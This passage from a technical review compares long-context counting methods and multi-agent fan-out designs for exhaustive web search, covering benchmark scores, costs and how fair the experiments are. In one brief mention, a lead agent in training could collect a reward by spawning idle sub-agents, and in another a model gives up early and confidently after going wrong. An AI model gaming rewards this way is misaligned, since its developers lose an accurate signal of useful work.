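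Yang and colleagues examined 148 wrong answers and found that none came from the program's arithmetic. They set aside unclear cases and those where the reference answer or the judge was wrong. In 51 of the remaining 104, the query didn't match the question. For example, a filter for "drawer 1" also matches "drawer 10". When the question was how many times the agent had modified a file, 21 of 36 queries also counted the times it had only viewed the file. TallyMem got 75.0% of these questions right, compared with 86.1% without the queries. Mistakes in the queries are easy to check because the system records each query and the steps it counted.

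Letting the model write free-form Python was less effective than giving it TallyMem's fixed query language. Across the 630 questions, accuracy was 66.0% with the fixed language, 62.1% with Python, and 61.9% with no query.

### Recursive language models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model write the whole procedure for processing a long input. They store the input as a variable in a Python session, and the model at first gets only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect the input, split it into pieces and call a language model on each piece, often inside a loop. The code stores the results in other variables, so neither the input nor the answer has to fit into the main model's context window.

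Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the pieces. On Oolong documents of 131,000 tokens, the score rose from 44.0 to 56.0, and the average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.43. When they removed the calls to GPT-5 mini, the score fell to 36.0, which is lower than when GPT-5 read the document directly. Code can count labels only after a model has read the texts and assigned them.

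The 12-point gain is uncertain because the 50 test questions, which are about labelled general-knowledge questions, appear to come from only two documents.

The improvement was much larger on Oolong-Pairs, a set of 20 tasks that Zhang and colleagues made from the same data. The answer to each task is a list of all pairs of entries that meet a condition. A 32,000-token document can hold about 800 entries, which form about 320,000 possible pairs. GPT-5 alone had an F1 of 0.1 out of 100. The recursive version reached 58.0 for $0.33 per task, about twice the cost of GPT-5 alone. Its F1 rose to 76.0 when the models it called could call others, up to three levels deep.

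A program suits this task because it can form the pairs once the model has labelled the entries. But labelling mistakes affect pairs more than single entries. If the model correctly recognises 90% of the relevant entries, and its mistakes are independent, it will recognise both members of a relevant pair only 81% of the time.

More calls to other models don't always help. On questions about code, a recursive version of Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 without such calls and 56.0 with them. *LongHarness Bench* gives clearer examples because it runs GPT-5.6 Sol directly, as a recursive model, and in mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent that works on files with shell commands.

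| Task | Direct reading | Recursive model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong-synth at 128K tokens | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| Find all 15 memos that contradict the others | 44% | 92% | 100% |
| Find all five people who meet several conditions | 58% | 44% | 42% |

On Oolong, the recursive model cost $3.70 per question and the coding agent cost $0.22. On the memo task, the recursive model cost $7.23 and the coding agent cost $0.58. A fourth task was to find every pair of programs that produce the same outputs. The recursive model found the exact set in only 2% of attempts, at $7.86 per attempt. With direct reading, the rate was 44%, at $0.78 per attempt.

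This approach suits Oolong, whose texts are independent of each other. But two programs may differ in only one detail, so the model has to compare them closely, and looping over separate pieces doesn't help much with that.

Dividing the work may also be unnecessary for short inputs. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a model trained to manage its own context. The model scored below GPT-5.4 on short Oolong documents and matched it only above 40,000 tokens, where direct reading starts to get worse.

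### Whether a model needs the whole input at once

Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and had agents search them and read short excerpts. When an agent's context became too full, it wrote a summary and continued from that. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Sol on four of seven benchmarks, with the total cost of each run at list prices.

| Benchmark | Whole input at once | Short excerpts | Cost, whole input | Cost, excerpts |
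|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, share of required answers found | 65.5% | 96.4% | $726 | $45 |
| Counting-Stars, exact answers | 76.6% | 81.2% | $44 | $5 |
| Loong, perfect answers about sets of documents | 44.4% | 53.0% | $1,090 | $253 |
| LongBench v2, multiple-choice questions | 70.8% | 72.6% | $79 | $90 |

Reading excerpts was more accurate on all four benchmarks and cheaper on all but LongBench v2. Claude Opus 4.5, however, scored lower with excerpts on LongBench v2 (67.6% instead of 68.0%).

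The seven benchmarks don't include Oolong. The agents were instructed to read only what they needed, and on the two benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues plotted, most runs hardly grew longer as the documents did. The researchers take this as a sign that the tasks require little information. An agent that read this selectively would miss most of an Oolong document.

To count items, a model must read the whole input, but it can read one part at a time if it stores its tally reliably. A summary may not be reliable enough. Belcak and colleagues point out that an agent that repeatedly summarises a series of coin tosses will eventually lose some of the results, and they suggest keeping the full record in a file. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that summarised as it read scored 46.0 on Oolong, about the same as GPT-5 reading the input directly, and 0.1 on Oolong-Pairs. The recursive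 version, which stored its results in variables, did much better on both.

### The model or the program around it

An Oolong score measures a model's own ability to keep track of a long text only if the model reads it directly and can't run code. A score measured this way is the relevant one for someone who pastes a file of complaints into a basic chat window and asks how many are about late delivery.

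When a program does the counting, the score depends on how well the model labels short texts and how well someone designed the program. Much of the credit belongs to the developer if they wrote the program, but the score also reflects the model's programming ability if the model wrote it. The coding agent raised GPT-5.6 Sol's Oolong score by 22 points, more than the 16-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at the same input length.

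Programs can also narrow the gaps between models' scores. On the four main tasks in *LongHarness Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60% when reading directly and 68% with its best program. GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% to 42.5%, and Qwen3.8-27B from zero to 38.5%. Direct scores therefore overstate how far weaker models will trail when used inside such a program, so anyone choosing a model for that purpose should test it there.

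Some systems also train on the task before being tested on it. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trains on Oolong's general-knowledge questions in documents of about 32,000 tokens and tests on the same task in documents of about 262,000. A good result would show that a system can handle longer documents than it trained on, but not that it can count a different kind of item.

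## Testing whether parallel agents and written plans raise coverage

As an agent collects a large table from the web, its context window fills with old search results. It loses track of what it has found and what is missing, much as a model can lose count of items in a long document. Developers have tried two main remedies. In fan-out, a lead agent splits the task among sub-agents that work in parallel, each with its own context. With an enumeration plan, the agent keeps a written list or table of the items and values it still has to find and updates it during the search.

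Parallel agents and written plans both usually raise scores. But a team of agents also tends to search much more than a single agent does, so a fair test has to separate the benefit of dividing the work from that of the extra searching.

### How a lead agent divides a task

Wong and colleagues gave their lead agent a tool that takes a list of instructions and starts a sub-agent for each one. The lead agent decided how finely to split the task, and it could also search and read pages itself. For the question about civil engineering degrees, it might start sixteen sub-agents and tell each to find one university's minimum grade average.

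A sub-agent's context typically contains its instruction and the results of its own searches, but not the original question or what the other sub-agents have found, so the instruction has to include every detail that matters. If the lead agent leaves out the starting year, one sub-agent may report the requirements for 2025 and another those for 2026. The advantage of this separation is that pages about Harvard never enter the context of the sub-agent working on Cornell, and the lead agent receives short reports instead of all the pages.

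The lead agent then merges the reports. In the simplest design, it reads them all and writes out the final table, which is another long-input task. If ten sub-agents each return 50 rows of five cells, the lead agent has to copy 2,500 cells without dropping any. It also has to remove duplicate rows by comparing the key columns. If it mishandles alternative names or two-part keys, it can leave duplicates in or delete correct rows.

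### Single agents and teams on WideSearch

Wong and colleagues ran seven model configurations alone and as teams, with four attempts at each of the 200 WideSearch tasks. Two of the configurations are ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

| Configuration | Cell F1, alone | Cell F1, team | Full completion, alone | Full completion, team | Searches, alone | Searches, team |
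|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 8.2 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.0% | 57.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 20.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 52.6% | 57.3% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 10.8 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 44.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| Doubao, reasoning on | 48.3% | 54.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 22.1 | 52.3 |
| Doubao, reasoning off | 49.0% | 52.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 8.0 | 14.8 |

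Every team had a higher cell F1 than the same model working alone, and six of the seven produced more perfect tables. The exception, Doubao with reasoning on, went from 21 perfect tables to 20 out of 800 attempts. Across all seven configurations, perfect tables rose from 107 to 153 out of 5,600 attempts, or from 1.9% to 2.7%.

Teams improved coverage. Cell recall rose by 3.8 to 7.4 points, more than precision did in every configuration. Precision rose by up to 4.4 points in six configurations and fell by 0.2 points for DeepSeek-R1.

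To achieve these gains, teams made 2 to 4.4 times as many tool calls as single agents, counting both searches and pages opened. Claude Sonnet 4 made about 520 calls per perfect table when it worked alone and about 1,080 as a team. Calls per perfect table roughly doubled or more for five of the seven configurations and hardly changed for the other two, Kimi K2 and Doubao with reasoning off.

### Division or extra searching

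The teams searched more, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. The published figures do allow two rough checks.

One test compares a team with several attempts by a single agent. Four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 alone took about 46 tool calls, compared with 39 for one attempt by the team. The best of the four had an average cell F1 of 66.7%, higher than the team's 62.2%, and at least one of the four was perfect for 5.0% of tasks. The best of four single-agent attempts also beat the average team attempt in the other six configurations.

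This comparison favours the single agent, because the scoring program used the gold table to pick its best attempt. Without the gold table, a user could expect a score between the single agent's average of 57.9% and its best of 66.7%, and the team scored about halfway between the two. The team is therefore the better use of the same number of calls unless the user can choose among the single agent's attempts, or combine them, well enough to beat the team's score.

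The other check compares a team of Doubao agents with reasoning off to a single Doubao agent with reasoning on. The team made about 20 tool calls and had a cell F1 of 52.8%, while the single agent made about 23 calls and had 48.3%. This suggests that dividing the work helps even without extra calls, but the evidence is weak because the team also opened about five pages, compared with about one for the single agent.

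Research on other kinds of work gives mixed results. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent built whole software projects, either alone or with permission to delegate. When allowed to delegate, it always did, typically to seven to ten sub-agents. At equal cost, delegating did no better than working alone on either of two benchmarks.

The team did get ahead early on one of them, where tests check each part of the program separately. On the other, tests pass only once a file that connects the parts exists, and the team wrote that file later, after a median of 11.6 minutes instead of 9.0. Many exhaustive tasks are closer to the first, since one row of a table rarely depends on another. A ranking is closer to the second, because identifying the five greenest cities requires all the figures.

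*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) is more favourable to teams. It plots success against the total number of steps taken by all the sub-agents, and single agents levelled off much earlier than teams. Teams raised success from 8.5% to 34.0% on Odysseys, a benchmark of long tasks, but only from 52.2% to 55.6% on Online-Mind2Web. A large table is a long task, so fan-out probably helps more with the 533-row concert list than with a list of three countries.

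### Training a team of small models

The teams in WideSearch used models that were not specially trained to delegate. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, both to delegate tasks and to carry them out. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

Their lead agent has only one tool, which starts sub-agents, so search results cannot clutter its context. In each round, the lead agent writes up to ten instructions and waits for all the sub-agents to finish. It then starts another round or writes the answer. The sub-agents can search the web and ask for a summary of a page.

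Xu and colleagues trained the lead agent and sub-agents together by reinforcement learning. The system makes several attempts at each question and receives a reward R for each one, based mainly on how well the table matches the gold table. The training signal is

advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the average and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. Every agent in an attempt receives the same advantage, and the method averages over the agents so that large teams don't count for more. Adding sub-agents therefore pays off only if it improves the answer. A drawback is that a sub-agent that did its work perfectly is still penalized if the lead agent loses its rows.

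This training needed far more tasks than people could write. Xu and colleagues took topics from an existing set of questions about Wikipedia tables and had Gemini 3 Pro turn them into requests for tables, with a target of 10 to 50 rows. Gemini answered each request twice. They dropped a task if the two answers agreed on fewer than 90% of the cells or the table had fewer than three rows, which left 20,000 tasks. If both answers omitted the same row, the gold table omits it too, so training penalizes a system that finds it.

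They also trained a single agent on the same data, which makes it possible to compare the effects of training and fan-out on WideSearch.

| System | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone, untrained | 20.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone, trained | 28.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B team, untrained | 31.2% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B team, trained | 40.0% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
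| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 41.3% | 20.7% | 0.4% |

Fan-out added 11 to 12 points of cell F1, and training added 8 to 9. Each gain was about the same with or without the other, so the two seem largely independent. Xu and colleagues describe the trained team as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, which is fair for single cells but not for whole rows. Neither system completed more than about three tables in 800 attempts.

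The budgets were not equal here either. During training, the team could use up to ten rounds of ten sub-agents with 20 turns each, or 2,000 sub-agent turns, while the single agent was limited to 50 turns. Few runs probably came near 2,000, but the larger budget could explain some of the benefit of fan-out.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether more turns or more sub-agents improve results. A single untrained agent soon stopped improving with more turns, which they attribute to its limited context. Adding sub-agents helped the untrained team at first, but its score fell when the number reached ten. The researchers think conflicting reports overwhelmed the lead agent. The trained team kept improving up to ten sub-agents, the largest number they tested.

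Another experiment used the trained model for either the lead agent or the sub-agents, but not both. Each option raised cell F1 by about the same amount. Using the trained model for the sub-agents raised row F1 and full completion more, presumably because sub-agents look up the values and one wrong value makes the whole row count as wrong.

### Moonshot's agent swarms

Moonshot calls its version of fan-out an agent swarm. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the company trained only the lead agent and kept the sub-agents fixed, so that a failed task would not change a sub-agent that had done its part correctly. All figures in this part come from Moonshot itself.

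Early in training, a lead agent may do everything itself, so Moonshot added a small reward for starting sub-agents. But the lead agent can earn that reward by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot discouraged this with a further reward for finished subtasks. It gradually reduced both rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result by the end of training.

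On WideSearch, the swarm's cell F1 was about six points higher than the single agent's. The swarm also reached a cell F1 of 30% three times as fast as the single agent, and 70% four and a half times as fast.

Moonshot limits its systems by critical steps, which measure waiting time rather than work:

critical steps = sum over all rounds of (lead agent's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the lead agent takes one step to start ten sub-agents. Nine of them take 10 steps each and the tenth takes 30. The run takes 31 critical steps but 121 steps in total. A single agent limited to 31 steps could do only about a quarter as much work. Critical steps are a sensible measure for a user waiting for an answer, but two systems with equal critical steps can cost very different amounts to run.

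The WideSearch comparison has another imbalance. The lead agent and each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps, but when the single agent's context overflowed, Moonshot counted the task as a failure instead of clearing out old results. On BrowseComp, the single-answer test, the same report gives the single agent 60.6% without clearing its context and 74.9% when it discarded its history at a set limit, while the swarm scored 78.4%. Discarding history therefore gave about 80% of the swarm's improvement over the single agent without clearing. Moonshot reports no such run for WideSearch, so some of the swarm's six-point gain there may come from avoiding overflow.

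The swarm also scored 58.3%, compared with 41.6% for the single agent, on an internal benchmark, but Moonshot designed that benchmark to reward parallel work, so the result is weak evidence of an advantage on ordinary requests.

At its launch in January 2026, *Kimi K2.5* could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls on one task. Kimi K2.6, released in April, raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 calls, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. At either model's limits, each sub-agent averages only about 13 to 15 calls, so it has to take on a small part of the task.

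Using a newer model may be a simpler way to get the same improvement. In OpenRouter's tests in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a cell F1 of 84.0% as a single agent, compared with 79.0% for the Kimi K2.5 swarm. However, the tests used different tools, and the newer model may have memorized more of the answers.

### A table as the search plan

*Table-as-Search*, from Alibaba, combines a team of agents with a written plan, which is a table in a database outside the agents' contexts. Each row is a candidate, and the columns contain its name, the conditions it must meet and the facts to collect. The system fills in cells as it finds information, and the empty cells are its remaining tasks.

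The system works in a loop:

1. The lead agent turns the question into column headings and creates an empty table.
2. If the table has too few valid candidates, the lead agent writes several different searches and sends them to sub-agents. Their finds become new rows.
3. If there are enough candidates but some cells are empty, the lead agent assigns a sub-agent to each incomplete row.
4. After each round, the lead agent checks whether the table looks complete. If not, it goes back to adding rows or filling cells.
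5. When the table looks complete or the system reaches its limit on steps or time, the lead agent exports the answer from the database.

In this design, unlike ordinary fan-out, the lead agent can query the database for all rows with empty cells instead of remembering them, and it does not have to copy thousands of values into the final table. Empty columns would also have made the missing deadlines and fees easy to see in the WideSearch task on top universities.

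Jeong's method for building Ko-WideSearch's gold tables also separates listing members from checking facts about them. The main difference is that Table-as-Search can add rows after it has started filling in cells.

The table shows average WideSearch scores for two models, each in three set-ups.

| Model and set-up | Membership F1 | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, alone | 61.3% | 48.6% | 26.1% | 2.2% |
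| Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary team | 68.0% | 56.6% | 33.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, team with table | 74.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone | 62.1% | 49.9% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary team | 55.4% | 45.7% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, team with table | 66.8% | 52.7% | 29.1% | 2.2% |

The clearest improvement was in finding the rows. Claude's membership recall rose from 56.0% for a single agent to 64.0% for an ordinary team and 72.4% for a team with the table. Precision also rose, so the team with the table did not simply include more doubtful rows. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse as an ordinary team than alone, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that an untrained lead agent can struggle to combine reports. With the table, the Gemini team did better than the single agent.

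Full completion barely changed. With the table, Claude produced two or three more perfect output tables in 800 attempts than it did with the ordinary team. The share of tasks it completed perfectly at least once in four attempts rose more, from 4.0% to 9.1%, so its successes were spread over more tasks, but it was less likely to repeat a success on the same task.

The paper's introduction overstates these results by claiming that Claude with reasoning off and a table significantly outperforms the ordinary Claude team with reasoning on. On WideSearch, Claude with the table had slightly lower average scores for completion, rows and cells, and only its best-of-four completion rate was higher. The figures for the team with reasoning on come from Wong and colleagues' earlier experiment.

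The table helped most when the answer was large. On answers with more than about 1,500 cells, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a cell F1 of 32.3% with the table and 21.4% as an ordinary team. This is consistent with the table helping mainly by keeping track of unfinished work.

*Table-as-Search* also comes closest to testing a written plan on exhaustive tasks with an equal budget. It groups tasks by the number of tool calls and compares the best of two attempts with the table to the best of four without it. The version with the table scored higher in every group, with similar or fewer calls. Both scores use the gold answers to pick the best attempt, but picking from four should favour the team without the table.

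### Which agent matters more

The researchers tested which part of the system matters most by replacing Qwen3-Max with the smaller Qwen3-30B in one role at a time, on a sample of WideSearch tasks.

| Weaker model used for | Change in membership F1 | Change in cell F1 | Change in row F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 58.1% to 33.3% | 48.0% to 22.9% | 25.5% to 8.6% |
| Sub-agents | 66.9% to 63.6% | 57.8% to 45.0% | 38.5% to 16.9% |

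Weakening the lead agent lowered membership and cell F1 much more than weakening the sub-agents did, which supports the paper's conclusion that the lead agent is the bottleneck. But row F1 fell more with weaker sub-agents (21.6 points) than with a weaker lead agent (16.9 points). The two tests have different starting scores because the lead-agent test used a mid-sized model for the sub-agents. The lead agent seems to determine which rows the system finds, while the sub-agents determine whether the values in those rows are right. Using cheaper sub-agents is therefore risky for someone who needs correct rows.

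A small model trained for search can still be a good sub-agent. MiroThinker-8B had a cell F1 of 36.0% alone and 59.0% as the sub-agent in a team led by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments did not include an agent working alone with a table, so it is unclear how much a written plan helps without a team.

### How items still get lost

A table with every cell filled can still be missing rows, as the example of Michael Phelps's medals showed. If the lead agent lists 36 of 40 members and the sub-agents fill in all their facts correctly, recall is still 90%, and starting more sub-agents for the same 36 rows won't raise it. Table-as-Search can go back to looking for rows, but the lead agent has to infer that some may be missing, because a missing row leaves no empty cell to indicate the gap.

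The paper's successful example illustrates this problem. The task was to list the TED Prize winners from 2005 to 2015, with the title of each winner's talk and the host city. The lead agent split the period into 2005 to 2010 and 2011 to 2015, and its sub-agents found 11 winners. It then had them search again for missing titles and cities, such as the host city in 2009. The researchers report that the system found all 11 rows and filled every column, while an ordinary team left several cells blank.

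But the two printed tables show different winners for 2006. The ordinary team's table lists Lawrence Brilliant, and Table-as-Search's lists Cameron Sinclair. If both won, a table with one winner for each of the 11 years would be incomplete. The printed explanation of the ordinary team's failure refers to a singer's first album, which belongs to a different task, so it doesn't clear this up.

Dividing a set can also create gaps and overlaps. If a lead agent splits the Taylor Swift concerts into "2010 to 2014" and "after 2015", neither sub-agent will look for concerts in 2015. If it splits them by tour, it will miss any tour it doesn't know about. Splitting by source, such as ticket sites and newspapers, produces the same concert several times. Splitting by calendar year is safer because each date falls in exactly one year, and the lead agent can check that every year has a sub-agent.

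Some conditions can't be checked within one part of a divided search. If ten sub-agents each search a different region to find England's five greenest cities, each has to return the figures for all its cities. A sub-agent that returns only its region's greenest city may leave out another that belongs in the national top five.

Sub-agents that edit the same document can also interfere with each other. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tests teams of agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Its team succeeded on 54.9% of online shopping tasks, where the sub-agents could work independently, but on only 10.0% of tasks that required them to search and then write in one shared document.

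A quota causes a different kind of error. One request in *Table-as-Search* was for 20 lighting sellers based in the United States. The ordinary team included some sellers that didn't qualify, one of them from outside the country, and had a membership F1 of 80%. The version with a table checked where each seller was based and reached 95%. A quota can also lead the agent to stop at 20 even if more sellers qualify.

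The lighting request is one of 20 business tasks the researchers wrote, each for a fixed number of items. Membership F1 on these tasks was 39.5% for a single Claude agent, 39.3% for an ordinary team and 55.9% for a team with a table. Using parallel agents alone did not help find the right companies. The higher score with a table shows that the system could find enough companies that met the conditions, which is easier than finding every one.

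### A fair comparison

The most informative experiment would test four versions of one agent: alone, alone with a written table, as a team, and as a team with a written table. This would show whether the team and the table each help without the other. A fifth version should make several attempts alone and then merge them into one answer without seeing the gold table. If it does as well as the team at the same cost, the team's advantage comes from extra searching rather than from dividing the work.

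All five need the same limit on total spending, including the lead agent, the sub-agents and the merging. Testers should repeat the comparison at several limits, because a team may waste money on coordination when the budget is small but outperform the single agent when it is large. They should also let the single agent clear old results from its context, as a sensible developer would.

Elapsed time should be reported separately. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the average number of sub-agents running at once, but warns that a high number doesn't mean they are doing useful work. It therefore also compares the actual running time with the time the same model and tool calls would have taken one after another.

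Low token use can also be misleading. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, the team of agents used more tokens than a single agent, Seed-1.8, on tasks where both had the same outcome. But Seed-1.8 often gave up early and confidently after going wrong, which saved tokens without helping it succeed. Tokens per complete table is a more useful measure than tokens per attempt, as long as enough tables are complete to calculate it.

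Every version should use the same model, search engine and page reader, and be tested at about the same time. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions. *Table-as-Search* used Google but printed some of Wong and colleagues' results, which came from Bing, alongside its own. *InfoSeeker* (2026), which presents a hierarchy of search agents, also lists Wong and colleagues' scores as baselines. Copying old scores saves money, but it makes the effect of a new design hard to separate from the effects of any changes in tools, websites and gold tables.

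Testers need to run each task several times because both searching and delegation vary from run to run. They should also compare the systems task by task, since one unusual task can change the average. In the coding study, one project, hush, accounted for 2.5 points of a team's advantage in average score over a single agent. The single agent scored 13.0 on that project and the team scored 87.7.

The main results should be membership recall and precision, full completion and total cost, with cell F1 to show whether the values are right. Recall measures coverage most directly and can reveal a modest improvement with far fewer tasks than full completion can. Testers would need about 1,400 tasks per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in full completion from 16% to 20% if the systems worked on different tasks. Giving both systems the same tasks reduces that number, but 200 may still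 be too few.

To help find out why rows are missing, testers can do an extra run in which they give the lead agent the complete list of row keys and ask the team to fill in the other columns. If the table is then nearly perfect, the original problem was finding the rows. If rows are still missing, the lead agent either failed to assign them or lost them while merging the reports.
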